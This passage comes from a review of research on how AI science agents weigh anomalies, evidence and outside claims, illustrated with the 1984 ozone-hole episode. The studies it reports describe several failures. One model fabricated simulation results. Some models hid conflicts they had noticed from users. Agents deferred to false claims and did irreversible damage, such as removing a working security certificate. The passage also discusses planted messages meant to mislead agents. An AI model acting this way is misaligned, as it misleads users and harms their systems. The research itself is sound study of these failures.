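The room with ordinary physics tests for the opposite error. Across all 12 models, the grader rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room because they claimed a law that did not exist or explained ordinary behaviour in a way the experiments did not support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after equal pushes. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a different starting speed could explain the distance. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 failed in all three of their runs in this room. GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5 did not fail in any, so the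 strongest model's caution did not reduce its discoveries.

GPT-6-Astra's successes show that an agent can design an experiment to distinguish between competing laws without help. In the colour-swapping room, a red and a blue ball exchanged colours when they collided and changed back when they collided again. This could happen if the balls swapped colours or if each ball flipped between red and blue. The agent then collided two red balls, which would both stay red under the swapping law and both turn blue under the flipping law. Both stayed red, consistent with swapping.

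### Laws that miss the agent's own data

Agents tested on *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) learn at the start that the laws may differ from our own, so their results show whether they can work out a new law but not whether they would suspect one. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one, the force between particles periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible masses pull on everything else. In up to 16 rounds of experiments, the agent releases test particles and reads their positions with about 5% random noise. It then submits the law as code, with an explanation in words. The agent passes if the code predicts new trajectories accurately and a language model, using a human-written rubric, scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

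Of the 11 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively. No other model passed more than about 9% in five attempts.

GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Its predictions kept improving as it ran more experiments, but its explanations hardly changed after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its parameters. In the world with invisible masses, one GPT-5.5 run proposed a smooth trap that pulls everything towards the centre. The trap acted as a discrepancy term, absorbing an effect whose cause the agent had not identified, and predicted new trajectories badly.

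In some failed runs, the agent found evidence of the unfamiliar physics but dismissed it. In one run in the same world, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed the excess to noise and the chaotic effect of close encounters. In two runs in a world with three hidden kinds of particle, it inferred from the data that the particles pulled with different strengths, then discarded the finding as overfitting.

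Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 50 failed runs by their main cause. In 15 the agent never considered the right kind of law, in 9 it failed to design experiments that would separate rival laws, and in 4 it mistook a real effect for noise. The counts are rough because Opus 4.7 sorted its own failures along with those of GPT-5.5. They also don't show that Opus 4.7 handles noise badly in general. In a test with 50% noise, it noticed that two identical experiments had given different results, considered whether noise or chaos was responsible, and planned to average repeated trials.

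Chance can also determine whether an agent runs the experiments it needs to find the law. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force differed only in their random seed. One run followed the particles long enough to see their velocities oscillate, and found the law. The other guessed a steady attraction from the early motion, then ran ever shorter experiments, which all agreed with the guess because the force had no time to reverse.

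He, Wang and colleagues replayed 31 archived DiscoverPhysics runs from three agents in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (August 2026). One agent had everything it needed for a residual test, yet submitted a law that was 3.7 standard deviations away from the observations it had collected itself. Even a single reading would land that far out by chance only about once in 4,600 tries.

Another agent identified the wrong force, even though its law passed the residual test and reproduced every held-out trajectory to within the noise. The agent had experimented only under conditions where the wrong force law and the right one predict the same motion. A record of the conditions it had never tried would have helped it more than any measure of fit.

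### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

An agent can also make an anomaly disappear without finding its cause. If the survey vehicle subtracts 2.0 °C from every thermometer reading, the residual over the vent falls to zero, whether or not the thermometer is biased. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often this happens.

The test used 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 genes that switch one another on and off, three external signals and three measurable traits. Every organism had one hidden fault: a gene stuck high, a gene stuck low, or a signal that never turned off. The names were invented, so no model could look up the answer. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and turning on signals. It then had to name the fault, with no chance to revise its answer, before it could try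 to restore the organism to health.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5 each worked on every organism, for a total of 420 sessions. All seven models repaired organisms more often than they diagnosed them. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 but scored only 55% and 35% on diagnosis, respectively. Changing a gene further along the chain of effects can cancel out a fault elsewhere, so a successful repair is weak evidence of where the fault was.

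Gogleva and colleagues then found that running more experiments did not help. Each model's longer sessions led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, against 29% for its shorter ones. The models could usually have obtained the evidence they needed. By simulating every possible fault and every possible experiment, the team found that the available experiments could identify the true fault in 53 of the 60 organisms.

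The agents chose their experiments poorly but still came across the evidence. Of the tests they chose, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from a rival that fitted the initial symptoms, compared with 19.2% for random choice. An agent that ranked tests by expected information gain should do much better. But even an agent choosing at random is nearly certain to run a discriminating test within 20 experiments. In 91% of sessions the agent ran one before it committed to a diagnosis, and it typically ran 16 more experiments afterwards. The diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions.

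One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would. The agent ran more experiments, named G008 anyway, and then repaired the organism. None of its single-gene tests had been decisive by the study's criterion, so it overlooked evidence that consistently pointed away from G008. After it had committed to its answer and could no longer change it, the agent ran a test that refuted G008. A trait measured 0.60, where a fault in G008 would give 0.79.

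Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of sessions where they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, in 4% where they had pushed it in only one direction, and in none where they had never touched it. The pattern held for all seven models. Opposite changes to the same gene may make its role easier to see, but an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly. Gogleva and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate these explanations, so instructing agents to test everything in both directions might help much less than the 71% suggests.

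### Where the reasoning fails

To find which step fails, the team gave the models less and less help with the same kind of evidence. They took records of real sessions, almost all from Claude Opus 4.6, and cut each off just before the diagnosis. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and the reading each fault predicts | 97–100% |
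| A full record, two possible faults, and the reading each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| A full record and two possible faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| A full record only | 37–77% |
| A live session in which the model chose its own experiments | 9–58% |

The second row shows that the models can find the decisive result in a record of about 22 experiments. The large drop comes in the third row, where the models have to work out what each fault would do to the readings. With two faults to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, and the weakest models did no better than that. The pattern was the same with records that Qwen 3.5 had written.

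The last two rows differ because the model's choice of experiments also affects how many faults it diagnoses. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the faults in its own sessions but 37% when it read records from the stronger model.

The models were also poor at recognising uninformative results. When Gogleva and colleagues gave them results for which both faults predicted nearly the same reading, the models gave the right answer, "undetermined", in only 30% to 53% of cases. Otherwise they usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer. When they already had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it on such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. A vehicle that reasoned this way could accept or reject the existence of a vent because of ordinary scatter in its readings.

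### Ignored evidence and exact arithmetic

An earlier audit, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026), found similar problems but could not locate their cause. It covered more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in eight areas, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of the runs, the team labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief.

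In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence refuted it. It ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

These figures count runs, so 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. An agent whose first hypothesis was right also had nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that mostly follow a set procedure, where skipping a result may do no harm. The rate was 60% on tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is harder to excuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and agreed with human experts about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 runs.

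*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) seems to contradict all this. It tests whether language models can update probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the main test, the model has to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to, using up to six experiments. It receives the prior probability of each class and the exact formulas for the probability of each result. After each experiment it states new probabilities, which the team compared with the correct values.

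Models that had to answer immediately did badly, while those that could reason at length first came very close to the exact answer. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model, identified the protein as well as ideal Bayesian inference would have. In a harder version, where the formulas had no exact solution, Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but, having no way to run one, reported made-up results. When it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal performance.

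Both findings can be true because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each explanation. Filbry and colleagues gave their models the formulas for calculating it, while Gogleva and colleagues withheld it in the probes where accuracy dropped. When Gogleva's team supplied the predictions, their models were nearly perfect too.

Suppose an agent on the survey vehicle thinks a vent and a biased thermometer are equally likely. The misfit disappears when the vehicle leaves and reappears when it returns. If a designer has supplied the earlier probabilities of this result, 80% with a vent and 5% with a biased thermometer, the agent will correctly raise the probability of a vent to 94%. If the agent has to estimate those probabilities itself and fails to see that a bias would travel with the vehicle, it might put both at 80%. It would then calculate a Bayes factor of 1, again with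 correct arithmetic, and leave the probability of a vent at 50%.

In the protein test, the true class is always on the list, so the agent never has to think of a new explanation. The agent is also asked for updated probabilities after every experiment, while the agents in the audit had to decide for themselves when to reconsider. In the same study's version of Twenty Questions, the models estimated the probability of each answer themselves. Some reasoning models stayed mostly consistent with their own estimates for up to ten questions, but the test did not check whether those estimates were right.

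Part of the gap may come from limits on the models' answers and tools. Gogleva's team limited answers about a full record to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, and the models could not run code. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models often spent thousands of tokens checking an answer that was already correct. Predicting how a fault spreads through 20 connected genes takes a much longer calculation than most in that study, so models with a higher token limit and a programming tool might do considerably better. The seven models are also older than the ones in LongChang.

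### Remedies

He and colleagues tried showing the agent the missing checks. After each experiment, their software displays how far the current law is from the data, in standard deviations, and the range of conditions the agent has explored. The agent must acknowledge both in a sentence before it acts. The placement mattered, since an agent given the same information at the top of its instructions never mentioned it during an entire run.

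He and colleagues compared two runs in the world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the display, the agent tried twelve laws, all with errors more than twenty times what noise alone would cause, and submitted one that described the wrong kind of field. With the display, the agent was also stuck until the fourth round, when it wrote that the misfit was far above the noise and that it would stop collecting similar data and test for different kinds of particle. Its final law gave the correct ratio of strengths, 1 to 3 to −2, and its predictions were ninety times more accurate. They present this as a single worked example, not an evaluation, so it shows that such a display can help but not how often.

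Another approach makes the agent keep a formal record of its hypotheses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which the agent registers each hypothesis with a testable prediction and the probability it assigns to the hypothesis. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as trustworthy. The software lets it call a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. The agent must set aside any hypothesis it cannot test further and give a reason. Nothing in the record can be deleted.

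They tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structure a fixed computer model of atoms prefers, and why. A GPT-5.5 agent that only made and revised plans spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the same model usually revised a probability after receiving a piece of evidence. In one case, it lowered the probability of an explanation from textbook chemistry from 0.50 to 0.14 after testing it. A person can see in the record which evidence caused the change.

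The comparison measured how the agents worked, not whether they reached better answers, and it used three runs for each kind of agent. The agent also judges its own evidence and picks its own probabilities. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted. The agent may have given high starting probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may not have tested its favourites hard enough. Weaker models gained less. GPT-5.4-mini left about a third of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and never attached results to them.

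Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that software around the model can solve the problem. In their analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of surrounding software for 1.5%. They also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs, but in tasks that require hypothesis testing, this helped only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. They conclude that developers will have to train models to reason better.

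Their experiment compared only two general-purpose designs, which differ in how the agent issues its commands. Neither calculated a residual or made the agent write down what each rival explanation predicts, so the 1.5% is little evidence about software that does these things. EvoSCM requires such predictions before each experiment, the step where Gogleva's models failed. But the predictions that helped those models came from a simulator of the true organism. An agent has to build its own model first, and if that model is wrong, its predictions may be wrong too.

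### What the simulations leave out

In LongChang, DiscoverPhysics and the organism study, the instruments are never faulty. Wiemann and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, whose readings contain random noise but no systematic errors. The simulated organisms have genetic faults, but the measurements of their traits are sound. As in HYDRA's games, an agent could attribute every lasting anomaly to the world rather than to its instruments without losing marks.

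Other simulations have the opposite gap. In *Onnes* (July 2026), every anomaly is a known kind of fault, so an agent never has to consider a discovery. *Onnes* simulates the refrigerators that keep quantum computers close to absolute zero, with six kinds of fault. Three of them look alike on the thermometers and differ only in gas flow or pressure. Language-model agents with no worked examples detected faults about as well as conventional software trained on labelled data, but were worse at naming which fault had occurred.

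There is less evidence from real instruments. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (September 2026) describes agents that operated a real scanning tunneling microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely sharp metal tip. The agents could prepare the tip, a routine task. When something unexpected happened, they recognised that the instrument was behaving abnormally but did not identify the cause from the available data.

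Better reasoning would not always have been enough, because an agent cannot tell apart two physical states that produce the same readings. In LongChang, an agent that needs a new instrument can build one, but an agent at a real microscope can issue only the commands its interface supports, and their effects may depend on what has already happened to the tip. OPERA's staff found their loose cable by measuring the fibre delay again and reconnecting the plug, which no command to the detector's software could have done.

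## When an outside explanation contradicts the system's own assumptions

When a system cannot determine the cause of an anomaly from its own instruments, an outside explanation may come from a source such as another station's data, a scientist, a published paper or a second AI system. This explanation may supply the correction the system needs, or it may be wrong. In 1984, data from a trusted ground station suggested that a satellite was faulty, but the satellite had recorded the Antarctic ozone hole.

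### The ozone hole and the wrong wavelengths

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. Scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units (DU), each equal to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick. TOMS, a NASA instrument launched on the Nimbus-7 satellite in 1978, mapped ozone over the whole planet. The calculation that turns its ultraviolet readings into an amount of ozone is unstable unless it starts from an assumption about how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on the NASA data, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software therefore relied on 21 standard profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 DU.

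The software flagged any value below 180 DU as a possible error. McPeters gave two reasons in a letter that appears in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and other faults spoiled a few of them. Also, before 1983 nobody had reported a reliable value as low as 180 DU.

In October 1983 ozone over Antarctica fell below that limit. Data processing ran about nine months behind, so the team saw a sudden jump in the number of flags in mid-1984. The team first suspected the instrument, which was long past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. It then compared the satellite's measurements with those from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data it had. The station reported about 300 DU where the satellite had measured less than 180.

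The satellite's readings were correct. The station's staff had taken theirs at the wrong wavelengths. New readings from the same station agreed with the satellite in October 1984, and the group responsible for the faulty data withdrew them in 1986. The NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in December 1984, but Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, with measurements from their own station at Halley Bay.

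NASA's software kept every ozone value, contrary to a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw the low values away. McPeters traces the story to a television interview with a colleague who was not working on the ozone data at the time. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits that he often told the story himself, and now blames poor communication between research groups. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm values near 200 DU at Halley Bay. His letter went to a NASA centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that it reached the ozone team.

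Farman remembered events differently. In an oral-history interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. But the conference summary supports the NASA team, because its date shows that the team had taken the low values seriously five months before the British paper appeared.

Farman's complaint fits an earlier episode. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that in the winter of 1978, as a young programmer on the ozone team, he plotted where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970–71. The failures caused by unreasonably low ozone lay mostly over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour and left the matter unresolved, which suggests that flagging data helps only if someone has the job of explaining the flags.

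The South Pole data misled the team by supporting its old assumption. Suppose the team had given the low ozone values a 50% chance of being real, and that the station gave a wrong figure one time in 50. The station's report would then have cut that chance to 2%. A system told to stop investigating whenever its trusted reference disagreed with the data would have stopped there. But the question remained open because the satellite's values were normal outside the polar region, which a failing instrument would not easily explain.

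In his letter, Shanklin reported low ozone and wondered whether the 1982 eruption of the volcano El Chichón had caused it. His measurement was correct, but the cause turned out to be chlorine from industrial gases. A system that receives such a letter should judge the observation and the explanation separately.

### The arithmetic of testimony

Bayes' rule treats a statement from an outside source like any other evidence, multiplying the odds by the statement's Bayes factor. After two thermometers agreed, the survey vehicle's probability of a vent was 8%, or odds of about 0.087 to 1. Suppose a geologist on the support ship now reports a warm spring at that spot. If the geologist reports a spring at 90% of the places that have one and 10% of those that do not, the Bayes factor is 9. The odds rise to 0.78 to 1, or a probability of about 44%.

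The table gives the result for several kinds of testimony, starting from 8% each time.

| Testimony | Bayes factor | Probability of a vent |
|---|---|---|
| The geologist reports a spring | 9 | 44% |
| A volunteer who reports a spring wherever the vehicle stops does so again | 1 | 8% |
| The geologist reports that there is no spring | 1/9 | 1% |
| Two geologists, working independently, both report a spring | 81 | 88% |
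| The second geologist simply copied the first | 9 | 44% |
| The second geologist copies the first half of the time | 15.5 | 57% |

Ten websites that repeat one geologist's report should count as one report, so it matters to know how each source reached its conclusion. In the last row, a second opinion that is a copy half of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.7, instead of 9 for an independent opinion.

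A good track record does not guarantee a high Bayes factor. At the earlier rate of one unknown source in 100,000 dives, someone who always answers "no spring" would be right 99.999% of the time, but the answer would not be evidence because it is the same whether or not there is a spring.

An outside explanation may also rest on evidence the vehicle has already counted, as when the geologist reports a spring only after seeing the 6.0 °C reading. The geologist can still contribute knowledge of the region, or a cause missing from the vehicle's list. Adding a missing cause can matter a great deal even without new evidence. For example, pointing out that the vehicle's depth may be wrong adds no information about the water, but in the earlier calculation, including that possibility lowered the probability of a vent from 8% to 0.9%.

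Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as the standard for whether a change of mind is warranted. They note that in ordinary conversation both the listener's initial confidence and the informativeness of the source are usually unknown. A language-model agent has to judge both from the text it receives, and several experiments have measured how well models do this.

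### Giving up right answers and resisting true ones

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They gave the models generated documents that argued for a plausible wrong answer to each question.

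In a multiple-choice test that also used two older question sets, the models followed the document more often than not on every set except one, whose false claims were obvious. Only about a third of their replies mentioned any conflict, and those replies were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply, so a user would not have seen it.

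When the models had to use the documents for a practical task, such as drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The plausibility scores came from the models, not from experts. Even so, the result is a poor sign for scientific use, because a wrong explanation from a colleague or a journal is usually plausible. The models also sometimes flagged a conflict in correct documents.

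Shapira and colleagues found that the models respond to source quality. They attached a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all followed a false claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Answers from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. Most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user only reported what the tool had said. An agent may therefore trust a user who says "the database lists a spring here" almost as much as the database itself.

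The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. In a set where half of the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of those from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score far better on a test that measured only deference to users, but it also refused most of the corrections.

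Researchers call deference to a user's false belief sycophancy, and trying to train it away can make a model stubborn. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two behaviours separately in four small open models. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Gave up a right answer when the user disagreed | Corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note | Corrected it when the user presented the note as an opinion |
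|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers when simply contradicted more often than they corrected wrong ones after reading evidence. The team then trained the models to withstand pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers 33 points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 54 points less often after reading a note. Training the models to resist pressure and accept corrections at the same time helped, but every model still had at least one set of questions on which the two skills did not both improve.

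There is evidence that sycophancy and accepting true corrections depend on some of the same weights. Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small open models, which have billions of weights. The models also became less willing to accept true corrections from reliable sources, though their performance on general tests stayed close to normal.

Models also give too much weight to agreement. In Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, four small open models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. When the peers disagreed among themselves, the models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 62.9%. Six peers who agreed on the right answer raised the share of corrected mistakes only from 32.7% to 51.5%. This effect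 was smaller partly because the questions a model gets wrong at first are harder. The peers gave no reasons and no sign of having worked independently, so their agreement, like that of sources that copy each other, was little more evidence than one opinion.

Language models can also rely on their training knowledge when they should set it aside. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse when a task called for answers that contradicted the model's own knowledge, unless the task needed no knowledge. In a survey vehicle, this tendency would keep a new vent off the map.

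A model can change its answer for different reasons. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked six models to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and then challenged their answers. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Depending on the challenge, 85% to 94% of those recalculated answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without any visible work. When users stated the opposite answer as their own opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A score that counts only changed answers misses this difference, because it doesn't record that Sonnet 4.6 responded to challenges by checking its work.

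### Claims that contradict the agent's own observations

The tests so far set a claim against what a model remembers, but an autonomous scientific system more often has to weigh a claim against something it has just measured. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images. On 920 questions that all the models had answered correctly, average accuracy fell to 51.7% after one false but persuasive message, although the image had not changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers and GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3%. Newer agents may resist better, because the models all date from 2025 or earlier and the team had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

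A vision-language model may give images more weight than text and still side with the text when the image is blurred and the text is clear. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, predicted models' choices with a rule that multiplies the evidence from each source by a fixed weight and adds the results. Under the same rule, a vehicle that gives its thermometer more weight than messages from the ship could still follow a confident message when the thermometer is noisy.

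Agents do better when they can calculate the answer themselves. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for a measurement that separates muons from electrons in a simulated light detector. In five runs, the background notes falsely stated that electrons would produce a larger share of early light. All five agents calculated the share, found it about twice as large for muons, and rejected the statement. The instructions had told them to calculate it, so the contradiction was hard to miss.

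One of the five then chose a different measurement and defended it by claiming that the spread of arrival times was 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It had checked the outside claim but not this one, and its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds.

Whether an agent checks a claim also depends on what the claim is about. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, agents received requests such as deleting a folder whose record showed one item inside. With no comment from the user, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs. When the user wrongly said the folder was empty, the rate fell to 28%, because the agents compared the statement with the record.

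A false claim had the opposite effect when it concerned something the agent had not opened. The user asked to cancel a named person's reservation, and the search showed one match but reported a count of two. Adding "there is only one" raised the share of runs in which 18 agents went ahead from 65% to 78%. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5, always opened the second reservation and never cancelled without asking. But when the search gave no sign of a second match, they cancelled in at least 93% of runs. The study proves that no agent can do better by reasoning alone if its searches return the same results whether or not a second match exists. Klymenko's proof about a single sensor has the same form, and the limit it establishes has the same remedy.

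Someone may also blame the system's own equipment or past work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent had finished its work correctly and a later message falsely blamed that work for a problem. The files contained the reasons for the work, but the agent could not reach the systems that held the facts refuting the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The worst of the 14 models tested caused damage in 60% of its runs.

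In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found that there was no replacement and recognised that removing the current certificate would take the secure site offline, but it removed the certificate anyway. Stronger models often did damage even after they had found the evidence that supported their work. The survey vehicle would fail in the same way if a message blamed its thermometer for the high reading and it "corrected" a sound calibration by 2.0 °C, which would also remove the vent's signal from the data.

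### Planted text and false readings

Some outside explanations are deliberate attempts to mislead an autonomous system into announcing a false discovery, overlooking a real one, or wasting time. The system usually cannot tell who wrote a message or why, but it can calculate how much weight to give the message without knowing. A person who wants the vehicle to divert will report a spring whether or not there is one, so a planted message has a Bayes factor of about 1.

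The difficulty is that planted messages resemble honest ones. If a fraction $m$ of such messages come from people who would send them in any case, and the rest come from sources as good as the geologist, the Bayes factor is

$$\frac{m + 0.9\,(1-m)}{m + 0.1\,(1-m)}$$

With $m$ at 0.1, the factor falls from 9 to 4.8, and the probability of a vent rises from 8% to only 29%. The factor could not exceed 10 even if the honest sources never made a mistake. Shared faults limit the evidence from agreeing thermometers in the same way. A way to confirm the sender raises the limit for messages because it lowers $m$, but better writing does not.

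Readings from outside sources, such as another operator's buoy, can also be false, so they need the same treatment as text. Over several hours, the vehicle can compare the buoy's readings with those from its own thermometer in water that both have measured. Agreement shows that the buoy usually works, but someone who controls it could still alter a single important reading.

Text can also reach a system through its camera. *VisualTrust* (2026) studies claims that appear as writing inside a video, where no user is pressing the model to agree. Frame-selection software may catch a brief caption but miss some of the evidence against it, which is spread over many frames. A rover that photographs a sign has observed that the sign exists, and it should store the words as a claim by an unknown author.

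### Safeguards and what they cost

Recording where each claim came from makes the arithmetic possible. The vehicle's log should record who made each claim, when, how it arrived, and what data its author relied on. The software can then count copies of a claim once and avoid counting the vehicle's own reading twice. If a source later withdraws its data, as the South Pole group did, the operators can find every conclusion that depended on them. Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol, which ties each change of belief to a piece of evidence, could hold these details. An agent's own prose is a poor substitute. Luo and colleagues found that models were less clear about which statements came from a document when the document was more formal. However, people seldom state their sources, so much of the log will be marked "unknown", and the system will have to guess how far two unknown sources overlap.

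The system can test an outside explanation with its own sensors by turning it into predictions. "There is a warm spring here" implies that the misfit will return at the same place, that sound will travel about 8 m/s faster, and that the water may contain vent chemicals. The results then matter much more than the geologist's confidence. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a general procedure of this kind. Before an agent makes a change, the software lists reasons why the change might be wrong, and the agent has to settle each one by observation, without altering anything.

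The procedure also lets the agent mark a doubt as unresolved and go ahead, which may be acceptable for a reversible edit but not for an irreversible step such as releasing a parachute. An explanation that predicts nothing, such as "some fault or other", fails this safeguard, and the system can set it aside until someone makes it more specific. A true explanation may also fail if the vehicle has no sensor that could test it.

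To let an outside claim change the order of its tests but not its model, a system must keep two running probabilities. In this case, the vehicle puts the probability of a vent at 8% using only its own sensors, and at 44% when it includes the geologist's claim. It uses the second figure to choose tests and the first to revise its map. Leaving the spot and returning has an expected information gain about the vent of 0.18 bits at 8% and 0.48 bits at 44%, so the half-hour trip moves up the list. If the misfit then disappears and comes back, the sensor-only probability rises to 58% and the combined one to 93%.

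Under this rule, an operator who requires 90% from the sensors alone would still ask for a water sample, using a bottle that the vehicle could have saved by trusting the geologist fully. The rule can also be abused, because a stream of false reports could keep the vehicle running tests until its battery is empty. The operators therefore need to cap the share of time and energy that the vehicle spends on outside claims.

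Safety limits, such as the minimum battery charge for the return trip, are out of reach of persuasion when they are in separate software that no message to the agent can alter. Mao and colleagues tested this idea with a gate in the software around the model, which reduced the damage from false accusations by 74%. A simple rule about evidence made the models less likely to accept blame. The gate relied on signals that the benchmark supplied, so a real system with poorer signals would probably gain less.

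Limits can also be too strict. Zhao's team told agents to do only what the user's words authorised. With the search that counted two reservations, this instruction cut the share of runs that went ahead from 54% to 9%, but it also stopped some agents from acting when there was only one reservation and nothing to ask. Limits can be wrong too, as Hakuto-R's altimeter filter was. That filter restricted what the software could accept as true. Limits on actions are safer, because a vehicle that may not descend below a set depth can still record that the sea floor is deeper than its chart shows.

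### Keeping the system correctable

A critic could object that a system with these safeguards checks every claim against its own sensors and assumptions, and so can never learn that those are wrong. The history of the ozone hole supports this objection. None of the 21 standard profiles had a total below 200 DU, and no amount of satellite data could have supplied the missing profiles. The team first extended the set by extrapolating from the profiles at 200 and 250 DU. Later balloon measurements showed that the extrapolated profiles had the wrong shapes in the lower stratosphere, although the totals were not far off. Bhartia and McPeters conclude that satellites still need measurements from inside the atmosphere, both to build the profiles and to confirm surprising results. The A-Lab's critics likewise supplied known disordered structures that its software had never been given.

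The system can keep these safeguards and still use outside claims. The vehicle gave the geologist's report a Bayes factor of 9 and changed its plans because of it, whereas a closed system would give every outside claim a factor of 1. The safeguards only keep the vehicle from revising its model on the basis of a claim until it has a test result of its own. It can freely add hypotheses such as "the depth may be wrong", since this takes almost no effort and may supply the true cause. Requiring tests also guards against the error of 1984, because a reference station that contradicts a satellite has to pass them too. The South Pole station's instrument might have failed a comparison with a second instrument, while the satellite was giving normal values over the rest of the world.

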